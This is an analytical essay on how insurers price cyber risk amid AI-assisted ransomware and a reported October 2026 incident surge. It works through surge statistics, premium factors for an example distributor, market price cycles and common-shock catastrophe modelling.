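Flaws in AI-built ransomware can also help the victim. AAP's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers found flaws in ransomware one criminal had built with AI and used them to keep the criminal from getting paid. An underwriter therefore can't assume that AI always raises severity, though better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

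EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* describes a September intrusion by a system of three AI agents, which the insurer Beazley's security arm examined. The agents tried about a dozen known attacks, which failed because the victim had patched its software. They then got in through a misconfigured application and took source code and database information. Beazley's technology chief said the agents used familiar techniques but found weak servers faster than human teams do. Basic security still stopped most of what they tried, which is encouraging for insurers that require it.

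Henderson says Kroll has worked on more than a dozen AI-run attacks. Together with the published cases, these are enough to show that most of the routes in the table are real. They give little indication of how common the routes are, since companies publish the cases they find most striking.

### The October 2026 surge

Claims Journal published the increases that firms reported to Reuters for October 2026. The firms counted different things and compared October with different baselines.

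| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Each up about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
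| Sophos | Flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

The median increase across these 11 firms was about two-thirds. Other firms described the surge without a comparable figure: SentinelOne worked more incidents than in any earlier month, Palo Alto Networks spoke of an "acute capacity crunch", and Microsoft saw increases across the board. The counts cover every kind of breach, not just extortion, so they include thefts such as the $6 billion hackers took from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October.

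Requests for help rose faster than cases. The cloud security company Wiz reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and GuidePoint five times as many calls from regular customers who wanted a response team. Requests probably overstate the increase, because a victim that one firm turns away will call others, and each firm counts the call. Completed cases may understate it, because a fully booked firm can't take on more. The true rise in breaches could lie between the two.

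The shortage of responders also raises the cost of each claim. Suppose the distributor's six-week recovery started a week late. It would have sold about $1 million of parts that week and kept 40% of the money after paying for stock and freight, so the delay would cost it up to $400,000, a third more than its original business-interruption loss. Its claim had already reached the policy limit, so the distributor would bear this cost itself. On a smaller claim, the insurer would pay most of it.

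Sophos's responders worked 23% more hours on the same number of incidents, so costs can rise even when the number of cases does not. If the distributor's $400,000 investigation had taken 23% more hours, it would have cost $92,000 more, which is only 2% of the distributor's total loss. Longer waits for responders are the bigger worry for an insurer, and one that has booked responders in advance should do better than one whose customers must find their own.

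### Who credits AI

Henderson told Hinton that his industry had changed more in the last six months than in the previous six years, which he attributes to AI. He says criminals once needed a gang to supply the encryption software, but a lone attacker can now steal data and demand money without it. He also sees newcomers from countries with little history of hacking. Meredith Schnur, head of the US and Canadian cyber practice at the broker Marsh, told Reuters that AI played a part in "a significant number" of her clients' incidents, as Insurance Journal reports. She also blames companies that take longer to contain attacks. Marsh and Kroll both gain business when companies worry about hackers, but their claims may still be right.

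Lauren Winchester of Travelers disagrees about the attackers' methods. She told Hinton that criminals have been slow to adopt fully autonomous attacks because "what they have is easy enough", but she expects AI to help them work faster and attack more companies. She also doubts that a record number of gangs means more criminals. Travelers counted 89 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, up from 84, but 20 groups were new and 21 had gone quiet, which looks like rebranding.

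A count of gangs may miss lone attackers, so both she and Henderson could be right. The terms that gangs offer affiliates are another clue. The Gentlemen at one time let affiliates keep 90% of a ransom, when other groups typically paid 75% or 80%. The higher share would make sense if the core group's software had become less valuable, as Henderson argues, or if skilled affiliates were scarce. Such a shortage would be hard to reconcile with a large influx of newcomers.

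Academic work gives the sceptics more support. Researchers at several universities, including the University of Strathclyde, found that AI coding tools mostly help criminals who are already skilled, because using them well takes knowledge. Much cybercrime already relied on automated tools and ready-made kits that needed little skill, so AI had less of a barrier to lower.

*Beyond the Hype*, an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI, argues that criminals usually innovate when a source of income dries up, not when a new technology appears. This explains why gangs with plenty of vulnerable VPNs to exploit might not bother with AI agents. It is also a reason to expect faster adoption soon, because only about a fifth of Coveware's clients now pay a ransom, close to a record low. A gang that earns less from each victim needs either more victims or better ways to press them, and AI offers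 both.

Woods, of Coalition, finds that AI's effect varies by type of crime and is clearest in email fraud. Coalition's claims frequency for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into a company inbox, rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026, while overall claims frequency was fairly stable through 2025. Email compromise used to take a lot of manual work (writing messages, stealing passwords, reading through mail), and AI can now do much of it. Extortion had less to gain from the same tools because it depends more on purchased access and on negotiation with frightened executives.

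### Testing the claim

Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October and 48 in the last two weeks of May. If the underlying rate had been the same in both periods, each of the 153 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either one. The expected count for each period would be 76.5, with a standard deviation of √153 ÷ 2, or about 6.2. October's count is 28.5 higher than that, a difference of more than four and a half standard deviations. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 200,000 tries.

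Marsh may have picked the two fortnights because they looked different. A year has 26 fortnights, which make 325 possible pairs. Even if Marsh had searched every pair for the widest gap, chance alone would produce one this large in only about one in 600 such searches.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, which is less certain. One hacked supplier can produce a dozen reports on the same day. If incidents typically came in groups of five, the standard deviation would rise to about 13.8, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in 25. Some grouping is likely, because the PHP flaws came to light in that October fortnight. A real increase is still the best explanation. If incidents were independent, the rate plausibly rose to between 1.6 and 3.1 times the May rate.

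New clients can't explain the rise either, because Marsh's client list would have had to grow 119% in five months. If the list grew by 10%, the rise per client would be 99%. This correction matters more for smaller changes. Travelers' claims for business email compromise were 57% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but if Travelers had also added 10% more policyholders, claim frequency would have risen only 43%. Coalition's 30% needs no correction because it is already a rate per policy.

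The year-on-year figures from Kroll and LevelBlue are more useful than a comparison of October with May, which may reflect seasonal patterns. A year-on-year rise can still mislead if the earlier month was unusually quiet, but Comparitech counted 684 ransomware attacks in October 2025, the third-highest monthly total of that year up to then.

Separating minor incidents from severe ones has the largest effect on the price. All of Rapid7's growth came from smaller intrusions, and the distributor's insurer pays nothing until a loss passes the $250,000 retention. If the October surge consisted mainly of intrusions that cost $50,000 to clean up, an insurer with similar policies could see incidents rise 41% with no increase in claims costs.

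None of this shows that AI is the cause. The extra incidents could just as easily come from a newly published security flaw, or from nervous clients reporting things they would have ignored in May. A better test is to compare growth where AI should matter most with growth elsewhere. Email fraud at Coalition passes this test because it rose while total claims barely moved.

Beazley's figures allow a rough version of the test for ransomware. Its ransomware cases rose 38% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so for every 100 cases in the second quarter there were 138 in the third. Beazley also reports the share of cases for each way attackers got in, where it could tell. The figures below apply those shares to all cases.

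| Way in | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 67 | 65 | −2 |
| Exposed internet-facing services | 14 | 39 | +25 |
| Malware | 14 | 26 | +12 |
| Other | 5 | 8 | +3 |

Nearly two-thirds of the growth came from attacks on exposed services, the kind of weakness that Beazley's technology chief said AI agents find quickly. Attacks using credentials, which criminals can buy without AI, did not grow. This fits the claim that AI is driving the increase, but a rise in published software flaws would explain it nearly as well. The number of newly published flaws rose almost 80% in the same quarter, and criminals can exploit them with ordinary tools. Winchester lists unpatched VPNs, which are also exposed services, among the old methods that still work. The malware growth came largely from fake prompts that trick people into infecting their own machines, a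 technique that doesn't require AI.

### Why claims files rarely mention AI

Claims records could resolve much of the uncertainty about how much AI adds if they showed which attacks used it, but they seldom do. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" where AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Allianz has confirmed few AI losses and warns that claims data may understate the risk.

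Proving AI's role in an attack can be hard. Baciu, writing for the security firm Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools*, concludes that a person and an AI model shared the work in a ransomware attack on British schools. The main evidence is timing. When a command failed, a revised one followed 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was one word or a complete rewrite, and a person would have needed longer for the rewrite. Choosing the next task took minutes, as it would for a human. But Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model the attacker used or whether someone was copying its answers across by hand.

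Few claims justify that much investigation. The distributor's forensic firm can do its job without knowing whether AI was involved, and the policy pays the same amount either way, so neither the insurer nor the victim has much reason to fund a longer inquiry. At least one insurer, Allianz, is building a framework to record AI claims by cause, according to Hinton. It has a category for losses that AI accelerated, which would include most AI-amplified extortion.

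Surveys don't provide the missing estimate. In a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Professional investigators struggle to establish whether attackers used AI, so the 84% mostly reflects what victims believe. Even an accurate figure would not be the one an underwriter needs. If a gang would have attacked anyway and used a chatbot to polish its ransom note, the attack counts as an AI attack but doesn't add to the frequency of attacks. CrowdStrike found that attacks by AI-using criminals rose 89% in 2025, but part of that rise may come from existing criminals taking up AI.

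A claims handler could record how the attackers got in, how many hours passed between the first break-in and the theft, and whether the attackers hit many systems at once, all without having to prove that AI was involved. If attacks became faster in several insurers' files while the methods of entry stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a box marked "AI".

### Turning the surge into a number

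The distributor's underwriter needs a figure before any of those records exist. Incidents rose by about two-thirds at the median firm in the Reuters survey. If extortion claims rose in proportion and the surge lasted through the first two months of the policy, it would add about 11% to the year's expected claims. If it lasted all year, it would add 67%. If Rapid7's experience is typical and the growth is in minor intrusions, the surge would add almost nothing. An underwriter who considered these three outcomes equally likely would raise expected claim frequency by about 26% over a base calculated from data that ends before October.

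The equal weights are a guess, and the argument about AI affects the price through them. A claim costs the insurer the same whether or not the attacker used AI, so the cause of the rise doesn't change the value of past losses, but it does change how long the rise is likely to last. A wave of attacks on a few newly published flaws should fade as companies install patches, which would favour the 11%. If cheaper labour for criminals caused the rise, attacks will probably stay high, and may keep rising as the tools improve, until defenders catch up. An underwriter who agreed with Henderson might put 60% on the full-year outcome and 20% on each of the others, and would add about 42%. One who agreed with Winchester might put 10% on the full-year outcome and 45% on each of the others, and would add about 12%.

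## Setting the premium for one policyholder

The distributor has never made a cyber claim, but that is weak evidence that its risk is low. A company with a 1% chance of a claim each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. For a company with a 2% chance each year, the figure is still 82%. So the underwriter starts from the claims of many similar companies, then adjusts for how the distributor differs from them.

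### Past frequency and severity

In an invented portfolio of 10,000 policies, each policyholder has a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and the average claim costs the insurer $250,000. The insurer should expect 100 claims and $25 million of costs, so the pure premium is $2,500 per policy. If it wants claims to take up 60% of its premiums, it divides $2,500 by 0.6 and charges $4,167.

A frequency of 1% is close to the US average. According to Hinton, US insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025 on 5.84 million policies, or just under one claim per 100 policies. But the average combines products with very different claims. Primary policies are the standard cover that the distributor wants. Excess policies pay only after a loss has used up a primary policy. Endorsements add a little cyber cover to another kind of business policy. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from the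 NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, draws on insurers' filings for 2024 and has enough detail to estimate a claim rate for each product.

| Policy type, US, 2024 | Claims reported per 100 policies | Closed claims that led to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.7 | 35% |
| Excess | about 10 | 5% |
| Endorsement | 0.09 | 31% |
| All | 1.1 | 26% |

An underwriter who priced the distributor's primary policy from the overall claims rate would start about a third too low. The mix of coverage behind that rate also changes from year to year. In 2025, the number of endorsements rose 54%, which lowered the overall rate even though insurers received 20% more claims.

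The right-hand column matters because frequency and severity must be measured over the same claims. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims, pays an average of $250,000 on 35 of them, and closes the rest without payment. Its total cost is $8.75 million. An analyst who multiplied all 100 claims by $250,000 would get $25 million, nearly three times the actual cost. The $250,000 in the invented portfolio is therefore an average over every reported claim, including those that cost nothing.

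Severity depends heavily on the customer's size. Hinton reports that Chubb's average claim for small and midsize companies fell from $215,000 to about $142,000 in its latest year, while Coalition's average fell 19% to $116,000. The average for Chubb's largest customers doubled to about $4.4 million. An insurer that applied one severity trend to its whole portfolio would overcharge small companies and undercharge large ones. The invented average of $250,000 would suit an insurer whose customers are mostly somewhat larger than Coalition's.

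### Why a few claims give a poor average

Cyber claims are heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of them accounts for most of the cost. The insurance broker Lockton reports in its *Cyber Insurance Market Update* that a small share of ransomware notifications produced about three-quarters of payouts.

The large-enterprise claims in Verizon's study, with their median of about $283,000 and a top 2.5% above $22 million, show what this does to an average. Actuaries often describe such losses with a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the claims follow a bell curve. The bell curve's spread, σ, follows from those two figures:

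σ = ln(22 ÷ 0.283) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 2.22

average = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $283,000 × 11.8 ≈ $3.3 million

The average claim is about 12 times the median and close to Chubb's $4.4 million. On this curve, the top 2.5% of claims account for about 60% of the total cost. An insurer whose past claims happened to include none above $22 million would calculate an average of about $1.4 million, roughly 40% of the true figure.

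Collecting more claims improves the estimate only slowly. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of claims, and on this curve the standard deviation is nearly 12 times the average. An insurer would need about 13,800 large-enterprise claims to bring the standard error down to 10% of the average. If its policies never paid more than $5 million on a claim, it would need only about 220. With that limit, the insurer no longer has to know how bad the worst losses are, and its customers carry that uncertainty instead. The real tail may also be heavier than this curve's, which is based on only two data points.

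Insurers' results swing as a heavy tail would predict. The insurance group Starr had a cyber loss ratio of 96% in 2024, according to the NAIC, and under 4% in 2025, according to Hinton. Starr collected $255 million of cyber premium in 2024, so even a large insurer's result in one year can be almost no help in predicting the next. A few very large claims, or a change in what Starr expected to pay on old ones, could explain the swing. Berkshire Hathaway's ratio was 86% and then 88%, which looks more like the result of prices that are too low, though two years is not much evidence.

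### Bringing past claims up to date

Lockton reports that claims from 2023 and 2024 are turning out materially worse than they first looked. Lawsuits are one likely reason, since victims of data theft may sue months after the attack. Claims by such third parties rose 30% across the US market in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026), which describes work by the insurance rating agency AM Best. If the invented portfolio's $25 million included only what the insurer had paid so far, and lawsuits later added 10%, the pure premium would be $2,750.

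The underwriter then has to adjust the figures to the policy period. Claims from 2025 occurred, on average, in the middle of that year. The distributor's policy runs from December 2026 to December 2027, so its midpoint is June 2027, two years later. If the average claim grows 5% a year, the underwriter should add about 10%.

It is uncertain whether claims will grow, because ransoms have been falling. Lower ransoms save insurers less than they seem to, since business interruption makes up about half of insured ransomware costs in Munich Re's data. Suppose ransoms make up 20% of the cost of a claim and business interruption 50%. If ransoms fell by a quarter, the average claim would fall by 5%, but a 10% rise in business interruption costs would cancel that saving.

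More frequent attacks can also cancel the saving from smaller ransoms. The NAIC reports that the average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell 77% in 2024, while the number of incidents they reported rose 22%. With the same assumed shares, the average claim would have fallen about 15%, but the pure premium would still have risen about 3%.

The underwriter might reasonably leave the distributor's severity unchanged and put the whole adjustment into frequency. The three equally weighted scenarios for the October surge gave an increase of 26%. The security firms in the Reuters survey counted every kind of breach, so the increase applies to all the distributor's expected claims, not only those for extortion.

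This adjustment relies on judgement because, as Currat and colleagues explain, cyber claims data can go out of date very quickly when technology changes. They add that nobody knows whether poor data lead insurers to charge too much or too little. Some observers think insurers add a large margin for uncertainty, while others think prices are too low because the market has never suffered a truly systemic loss.

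### Adjusting for size and industry

An insurer adjusts the pure premium for size and industry by multiplying it by a factor for each. If companies with about $50 million in revenue, like the distributor, have cost 1.5 times as much per policy as the whole portfolio, the underwriter multiplies it by 1.5. If wholesale distributors have cost 10% less than other industries of the same size, the underwriter also multiplies by 0.9.

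These factors need care because they are based on small groups. In the invented portfolio, 400 distributors would produce about four claims a year. Because claim sizes have a heavy tail, one large claim could make the industry look dangerous, and a quiet year could make it look safe. Actuaries therefore give the group's own record only part of the weight and the wider portfolio's record the rest. If the distributors' four claims implied a factor of 0.5 and the underwriter gave them 20% of the weight, the factor would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0, or 0.9.

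Insurers also use information that their claims don't yet reflect. Lockton's *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues* reports that insurers scrutinize healthcare, financial services, education and critical infrastructure most closely. S&P Global reporter Dyson (2026) writes that David Warr, who manages cyber insurance for QBE in Britain, expects insurers to raise prices industry by industry as attacks increase.

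### Judging the distributor's security

The insurer first uses a questionnaire to ask whether the distributor uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), whether it tests its backups, and how quickly it installs security updates. A "yes" can overstate the protection. For example, a company may use multi-factor authentication for its email but not for its remote-access software.

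Insurers or their suppliers check some of the answers by scanning the company's internet-facing systems for out-of-date software and exposed services. Rating firms turn such findings into a score. Tom Draper, Coalition's managing director in Britain, told Dyson that insurers choosing customers must scan as thoroughly as criminals do. If they don't, he said, their clients' problems "will then hit you on your loss ratio".

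Scans don't cover the inside of the network, and they go out of date quickly. The average time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours, according to CrowdStrike figures that Hinton cites. A clean scan in December can't rule out a flaw that someone finds in March. How fast the distributor installs updates matters more. In Verizon's data, companies fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38%. Currat and colleagues suggest also looking at a firm's wider risk culture, such as how many employees understand cyber risks, though this costs the insurer more.

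Currat and colleagues report that insurers also increasingly want a current list of a company's vendors, ranked by importance, and evidence that the company checks them. Companies that can show this may get broader cover, a lower retention or a discount. Suppliers are the hardest part of the assessment, because the distributor may know little about its cloud provider's security and nothing about the provider's own suppliers.

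There is little public evidence on how much each control lowers claims. Currat and colleagues cite research finding that cyber insurance can improve policyholders' security, and mention a US government project to link loss data to particular controls. This is not enough to set a discount for each control, but an underwriter can estimate the most that a control could save. In Beazley's third-quarter ransomware cases, attackers got in with stolen or guessed credentials 47% of the time. If multi-factor authentication stopped half of those attacks, ransomware claims would fall by up to 24%. The saving would be smaller if some attackers found another way in.

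Backups mostly lower severity. Suppose tested backups had removed the need for the ransom and halved the business-interruption loss in the distributor's $4.6 million loss. The insurer would have paid $2.25 million instead of $3 million, a saving of 25%. The distributor's share would have fallen from $1.6 million to $250,000, because the ransom sublimit and the policy limit had left it with most of the avoidable cost. Under these terms, the distributor has more reason than its insurer to want its backups tested.

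Companies that adopt a security control tend to be careful in other ways too, so claims files make the control look more effective than it is. Once insurers require a control, almost every customer has it, and the insurer has almost nobody to compare them with. Lockton reports that insurers increasingly treat specific controls and response plans as baseline requirements. When almost every customer has multi-factor authentication, a discount for it makes little sense. The useful differences between companies are in how well they use the controls they all have.

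### From pure premium to price

The table puts the distributor's price together. All the factors are illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | 1% × $250,000 | $2,500 |
| More frequent attacks in 2027 | × 1.26 | $3,150 |
| Larger than the average policyholder | × 1.5 | $4,725 |
| Lower-risk industry | × 0.9 | $4,253 |
| Better security than average | × 0.8 | $3,402 |
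| Expenses and profit | ÷ 0.6 | $5,670 |

The $2,268 difference between the last two rows includes the capital charge, the part of the premium that covers the insurer's cost of holding enough money to survive a very bad year.

An underwriter who shared Winchester's doubts about AI would assume a 12% increase in frequency and charge $5,040. One who shared Henderson's view would assume 42% and charge $6,390, a difference of $1,350 a year. Removing the 20% security credit would add about $1,420. The underwriter can check the distributor's security before quoting but cannot determine by December how long the surge will last, so the time is probably better spent examining the backups.

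An insurer that misses a rise in claim frequency can quickly lose money. In the earlier example, 10,000 policies at $4,167 each bring in $41.7 million of premium. If frequency rises 40% unnoticed, the insurer pays 140 claims costing $35 million, and its loss ratio is 84% instead of 60%. If it had also cut its price by 5% to keep customers, the loss ratio would be 88%. If commissions and running costs take 30% of premium, the insurer loses $5.8 million without the price cut and $7.3 million with it, instead of making the planned profit of about $4.2 million.

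A large insurer would see the change within the year, since 140 claims is four standard deviations above the expected 100. An insurer with 1,000 policies would expect 10 claims and get 14, but 14 or more happen by chance about one year in seven. Even after an insurer notices and raises its prices, it takes twelve months for every customer to move to the new rate if policies renew evenly through the year.

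### The price cycle since 2020

Insurers were caught out in this way in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware attacks became more frequent and more expensive. They responded by raising prices sharply, in what is called a hard market. Insurance Insider US's *Commercial P&C rate increases accelerate to 8.9% in Q3* cites a 2021 survey of US insurance brokers that recorded price rises of 25.5% in the second quarter and a record 27.6% in the third. John Doyle, then vice chairman of the broking group Marsh McLennan, spoke of a 90% surge, according to the same publication's *Cyber prices surge in Q3*. Insurers also lowered ransomware sublimits and began to require controls such as multi-factor authentication.

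The regulators' figures show the size of the change. The last column divides the premium that US-based insurers collected by their policies.

| Year | US cyber premium | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | $685 |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $9.69 billion | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | $1,621 |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | $1,277 |

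The average policy cost 2.7 times as much in 2022 as in 2020. The average fell in 2025 mostly because of growth in cheap endorsements, so the fall overstates the price cuts. A rate index avoids this problem because it compares each customer's renewal price with the price of their previous policy.

These indices show a long soft market, in which prices fall and terms loosen. Marsh's index of global cyber prices has fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023, and the NAIC counts eight straight quarters of US price cuts up to March 2026. *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that average rates fell 13% in 2025 and about another 5% by October 2026, which would leave them about 17% below their level at the end of 2024. Meanwhile, the US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, the highest since the pandemic-era ransomware losses.

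Sources disagree about the size of the latest US price cuts. AM Best says the cuts were steepest in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. According to Lockton's *Pricing stabilizing, innovating accelerating*, its median US price fell 1.9% in the last quarter of 2025. It fell only 0.5% in the next quarter, when Marsh also found US prices close to flat. AM Best may be describing a different group of buyers, since large brokers like Marsh and Lockton mostly serve bigger companies.

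Cyber insurance prices stopped falling in the United States before the October surge. Marsh's index was flat there in the third quarter, while global cyber rates fell 4%, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). No later reading is available, so nobody has yet measured whether insurers raised prices in response to the surge. The data firm GlobalData expects global premiums to grow 6.9% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, Insurance Journal reports, but more customers could produce that growth without any price rise.

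Prices can also mislead when cover changes. Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that low premiums may hide exclusions and sublimits that hurt companies dependent on outside technology. If an insurer cuts its price 5% but narrows its terms so that expected claims fall 10%, the customer pays about 6% more for each dollar of expected claims. Other insurers are broadening their cover. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson that cover is "broader than ever". If an insurer cuts its price 5% and adds cover that raises expected claims 5%, the customer pays almost 10% less for each dollar of expected claims.

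### Competition or better security?

Insurers have cut prices while attacks increased. They may have done so because competition forced them to, or because their customers became safer.

There is plenty of evidence of competition among insurers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that 43% of respondents to a survey of US brokers for the third quarter of 2025 said insurers had more money available for cyber cover, and that cyber prices fell more than those of any other line. Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh told Dyson that the British market was "a bit of a bloodbath". Prices there were 7% lower on average in early 2026, and 19% lower for companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion. But the pure premium for Chubb's largest customers was about a third higher in its latest year. Although Chubb's figures don't describe the British market, a discount for large companies is hard to reconcile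 with them.

AM Best's Christopher Graham says the ransomware surge in the last cycle raised prices immediately, whereas this time losses have risen while prices kept falling (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*).

Insurers' profits are part of the case that security has improved. Their combined ratio, which is claims costs plus expenses as a share of premium, has averaged about 70% in recent years, according to a broker's estimate in the NAIC report, so they could cut prices and still make money. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits faster detection of attacks, insurers' insistence on security controls, customers' own spending and insurers' withdrawal from unprofitable business for these profits. Coalition's figures fit this account, since its claim frequency held steady while severity fell. Its pure premium therefore fell by roughly a fifth,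 more than the average price cut.

The US loss ratio rose 4.3 points from 48.7%. It would have stayed level if safer customers fully explained the price cuts, because claims costs would have fallen as fast as prices. The indices recorded US price cuts of roughly 2% to 5% at renewals between late 2024 and the end of 2025. A 4% cut alone would have raised the loss ratio to 50.7%, so price cuts explain about half of the rise and higher claims costs explain the other half. On this rough calculation, better security did not offset the price cuts across the whole US market, even if it did at Coalition.

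The loss ratio may overstate the deterioration. Fred Eslami of AM Best told Mixides that large companies with strong security have for several years been moving their cyber risk to insurance companies they own, which the NAIC data leave out. The remaining customers would then be riskier on average, and the loss ratio would rise even if no company became less safe. An insurer still has to price those remaining customers. On the other hand, lawsuits still under way may push the 53% figure higher.

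If expenses take 30% of premium, insurers break even at a 70% loss ratio. With the ratio at 53%, they could absorb a rise of about 32% in claims costs without raising prices. Winchester's 12% would take the ratio to 59%, the equal-weight estimate of 26% would take it to 67%, and Henderson's 42% would take it to 75%, at which the market would lose money. Current US prices therefore seem adequate for the attacks of 2025, with a thin margin for 2027 unless the surge fades. S&P Global Ratings thinks a gradual rise in prices is more likely than a period of losses followed by a sharp correction, though it reached that view before October.

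A rival that used the same factors for the distributor but left out any increase for 2027 would quote $4,500, about a fifth less than the $5,670 quote that includes it. The distributor would probably accept the lower quote. Customers tend to choose the insurer with the lowest estimate of their risk, so policies sell for less than the average underwriter thinks they should.

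## Estimating losses that hit many policyholders at once

The $5,670 quote covers the distributor's own expected claims. The calculation treats attacks on the insurer's customers as independent, so a good year for some offsets a bad year for others. But a flaw in software that thousands of customers run could bring hundreds of claims in a month. Actuaries call a single cause of many simultaneous claims a common shock, and the insurer needs extra money to cover it.

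### How policyholders come to share a loss

Companies often share software without knowing it. CyberCube, which builds loss models for insurers, warns that manufacturers put PHP inside many products (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*). Customers cannot repair these products themselves and may not know that they contain PHP. CyberCube's database links more than 600 technologies to PHP (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*).

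Cloud services concentrate risk further. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025, according to Currat and colleagues. Smaller suppliers also add to the risk. Moody's Ratings found that the share of its rated organizations attacked through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025. Victims also depend on the same overloaded incident responders.

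Similar companies can attract the same criminals even when they have no supplier in common. In 2025 attackers hit the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, though nobody has confirmed a link between the attacks. Isaac Guasch of the insurer Tokio Marine HCC said in *How AI-fueled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering* that the attacks suggest campaigns against industries with similar technology, suppliers and ways of working. An insurer that listed every customer's suppliers would still miss this kind of connection.

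A 2006 paper by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Internal correlation is the tendency of systems within one company to fail together, and global correlation is the same tendency across companies. Insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation, because an angry administrator can wreck every server at one company without making an attack on any other company more likely. Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have high correlation of both kinds.

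Internal correlation determines how large a company's own worst loss could be, and so whether it wants insurance, while global correlation affects what the insurer must charge. Extortion can involve either. An affiliate who buys access to the distributor's network and encrypts every server causes a loss with high internal correlation only. A gang that steals files from a thousand companies through one file-transfer product causes losses with high global but low internal correlation, because it may never enter the companies' own networks. The worst case for an insurer is a shared flaw that lets a gang encrypt a thousand networks.

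### What a common shock adds to the price

In the invented portfolio, 10,000 policyholders each have a 1% yearly chance of a claim, and the average claim costs $250,000. If claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, give or take 10. An event that hits a tenth of the policyholders, with a 2% chance of happening each year, would bring 1,000 extra claims and cost $250 million.

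The event adds $5 million (2% × $250 million) to average annual claims, or $500 per policy. The insurer must also be able to pay the full $250 million in the year the event happens. If it holds that much capital and investors want an 8% return for putting it at risk, the capital costs $20 million a year, or $2,000 per policy. Ordinary claims, the event and the capital then cost $5,000 per policy, twice the $2,500 the insurer calculated from past claims.

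| Event | Yearly chance | Cost if it happens | Added expected claims per policy | Capital cost per policy | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | $250m | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Twice as likely | 4% | $250m | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Twice the reach | 2% | $500m | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

Doubling the chance of a mass attack adds $500 per policy, while doubling the number of policyholders it hits adds $2,500. An underwriter therefore needs to know which of the two AI has doubled. An insurer can reduce its capital cost by passing some of the loss to reinsurers, but the reinsurers must also hold capital against it.

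The correlation between any two policyholders in this example is tiny. If p is the event's chance and r is its reach, it is:

correlation = p(1 − p)r² ÷ variance of one policyholder's claims ≈ 0.000196 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 0.016

A correlation of 0.016 between policyholders raises the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly claims from 10 to about 140, because 10,000 policyholders make about 50 million pairs. An analyst comparing pairs of companies would hardly notice a correlation that small.

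Selling more policies would not protect the insurer from an event that hits many customers at once. If claims were independent, it would expect 200 claims from 20,000 policyholders, give or take 14, so its results would become steadier relative to its size. But an event that reaches a tenth of those policyholders brings 2,000 claims and costs $500 million.

### Inside a catastrophe model

An insurer can't estimate a 2% annual chance from its own records, because ten years pass without such an event 82% of the time. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate rare large events, to estimate how much a portfolio could lose and how often. Currat and colleagues count three major vendors of these models for cyber risk. CyberCube, Moody's and Guidewire are the best known. Insurers may also build their own simpler models.

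The modeller first uses software to scan each policyholder's internet-facing systems and record which cloud services, email provider and programs it uses. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) describes such a scan by Cyberwrite, which sells risk analytics to insurers. In a random sample of 50,000 companies, 50.1% used Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The share was 32% among companies with revenue under $1 million and 64% among those with revenue between $50 million and $250 million.

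A scan can miss how much a company relies on the technology it uses. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, points out that a scan can reveal that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily reveal what for. The same is true of email. If email failed for a day, some distributors could take orders by telephone, and others would stop shipping.

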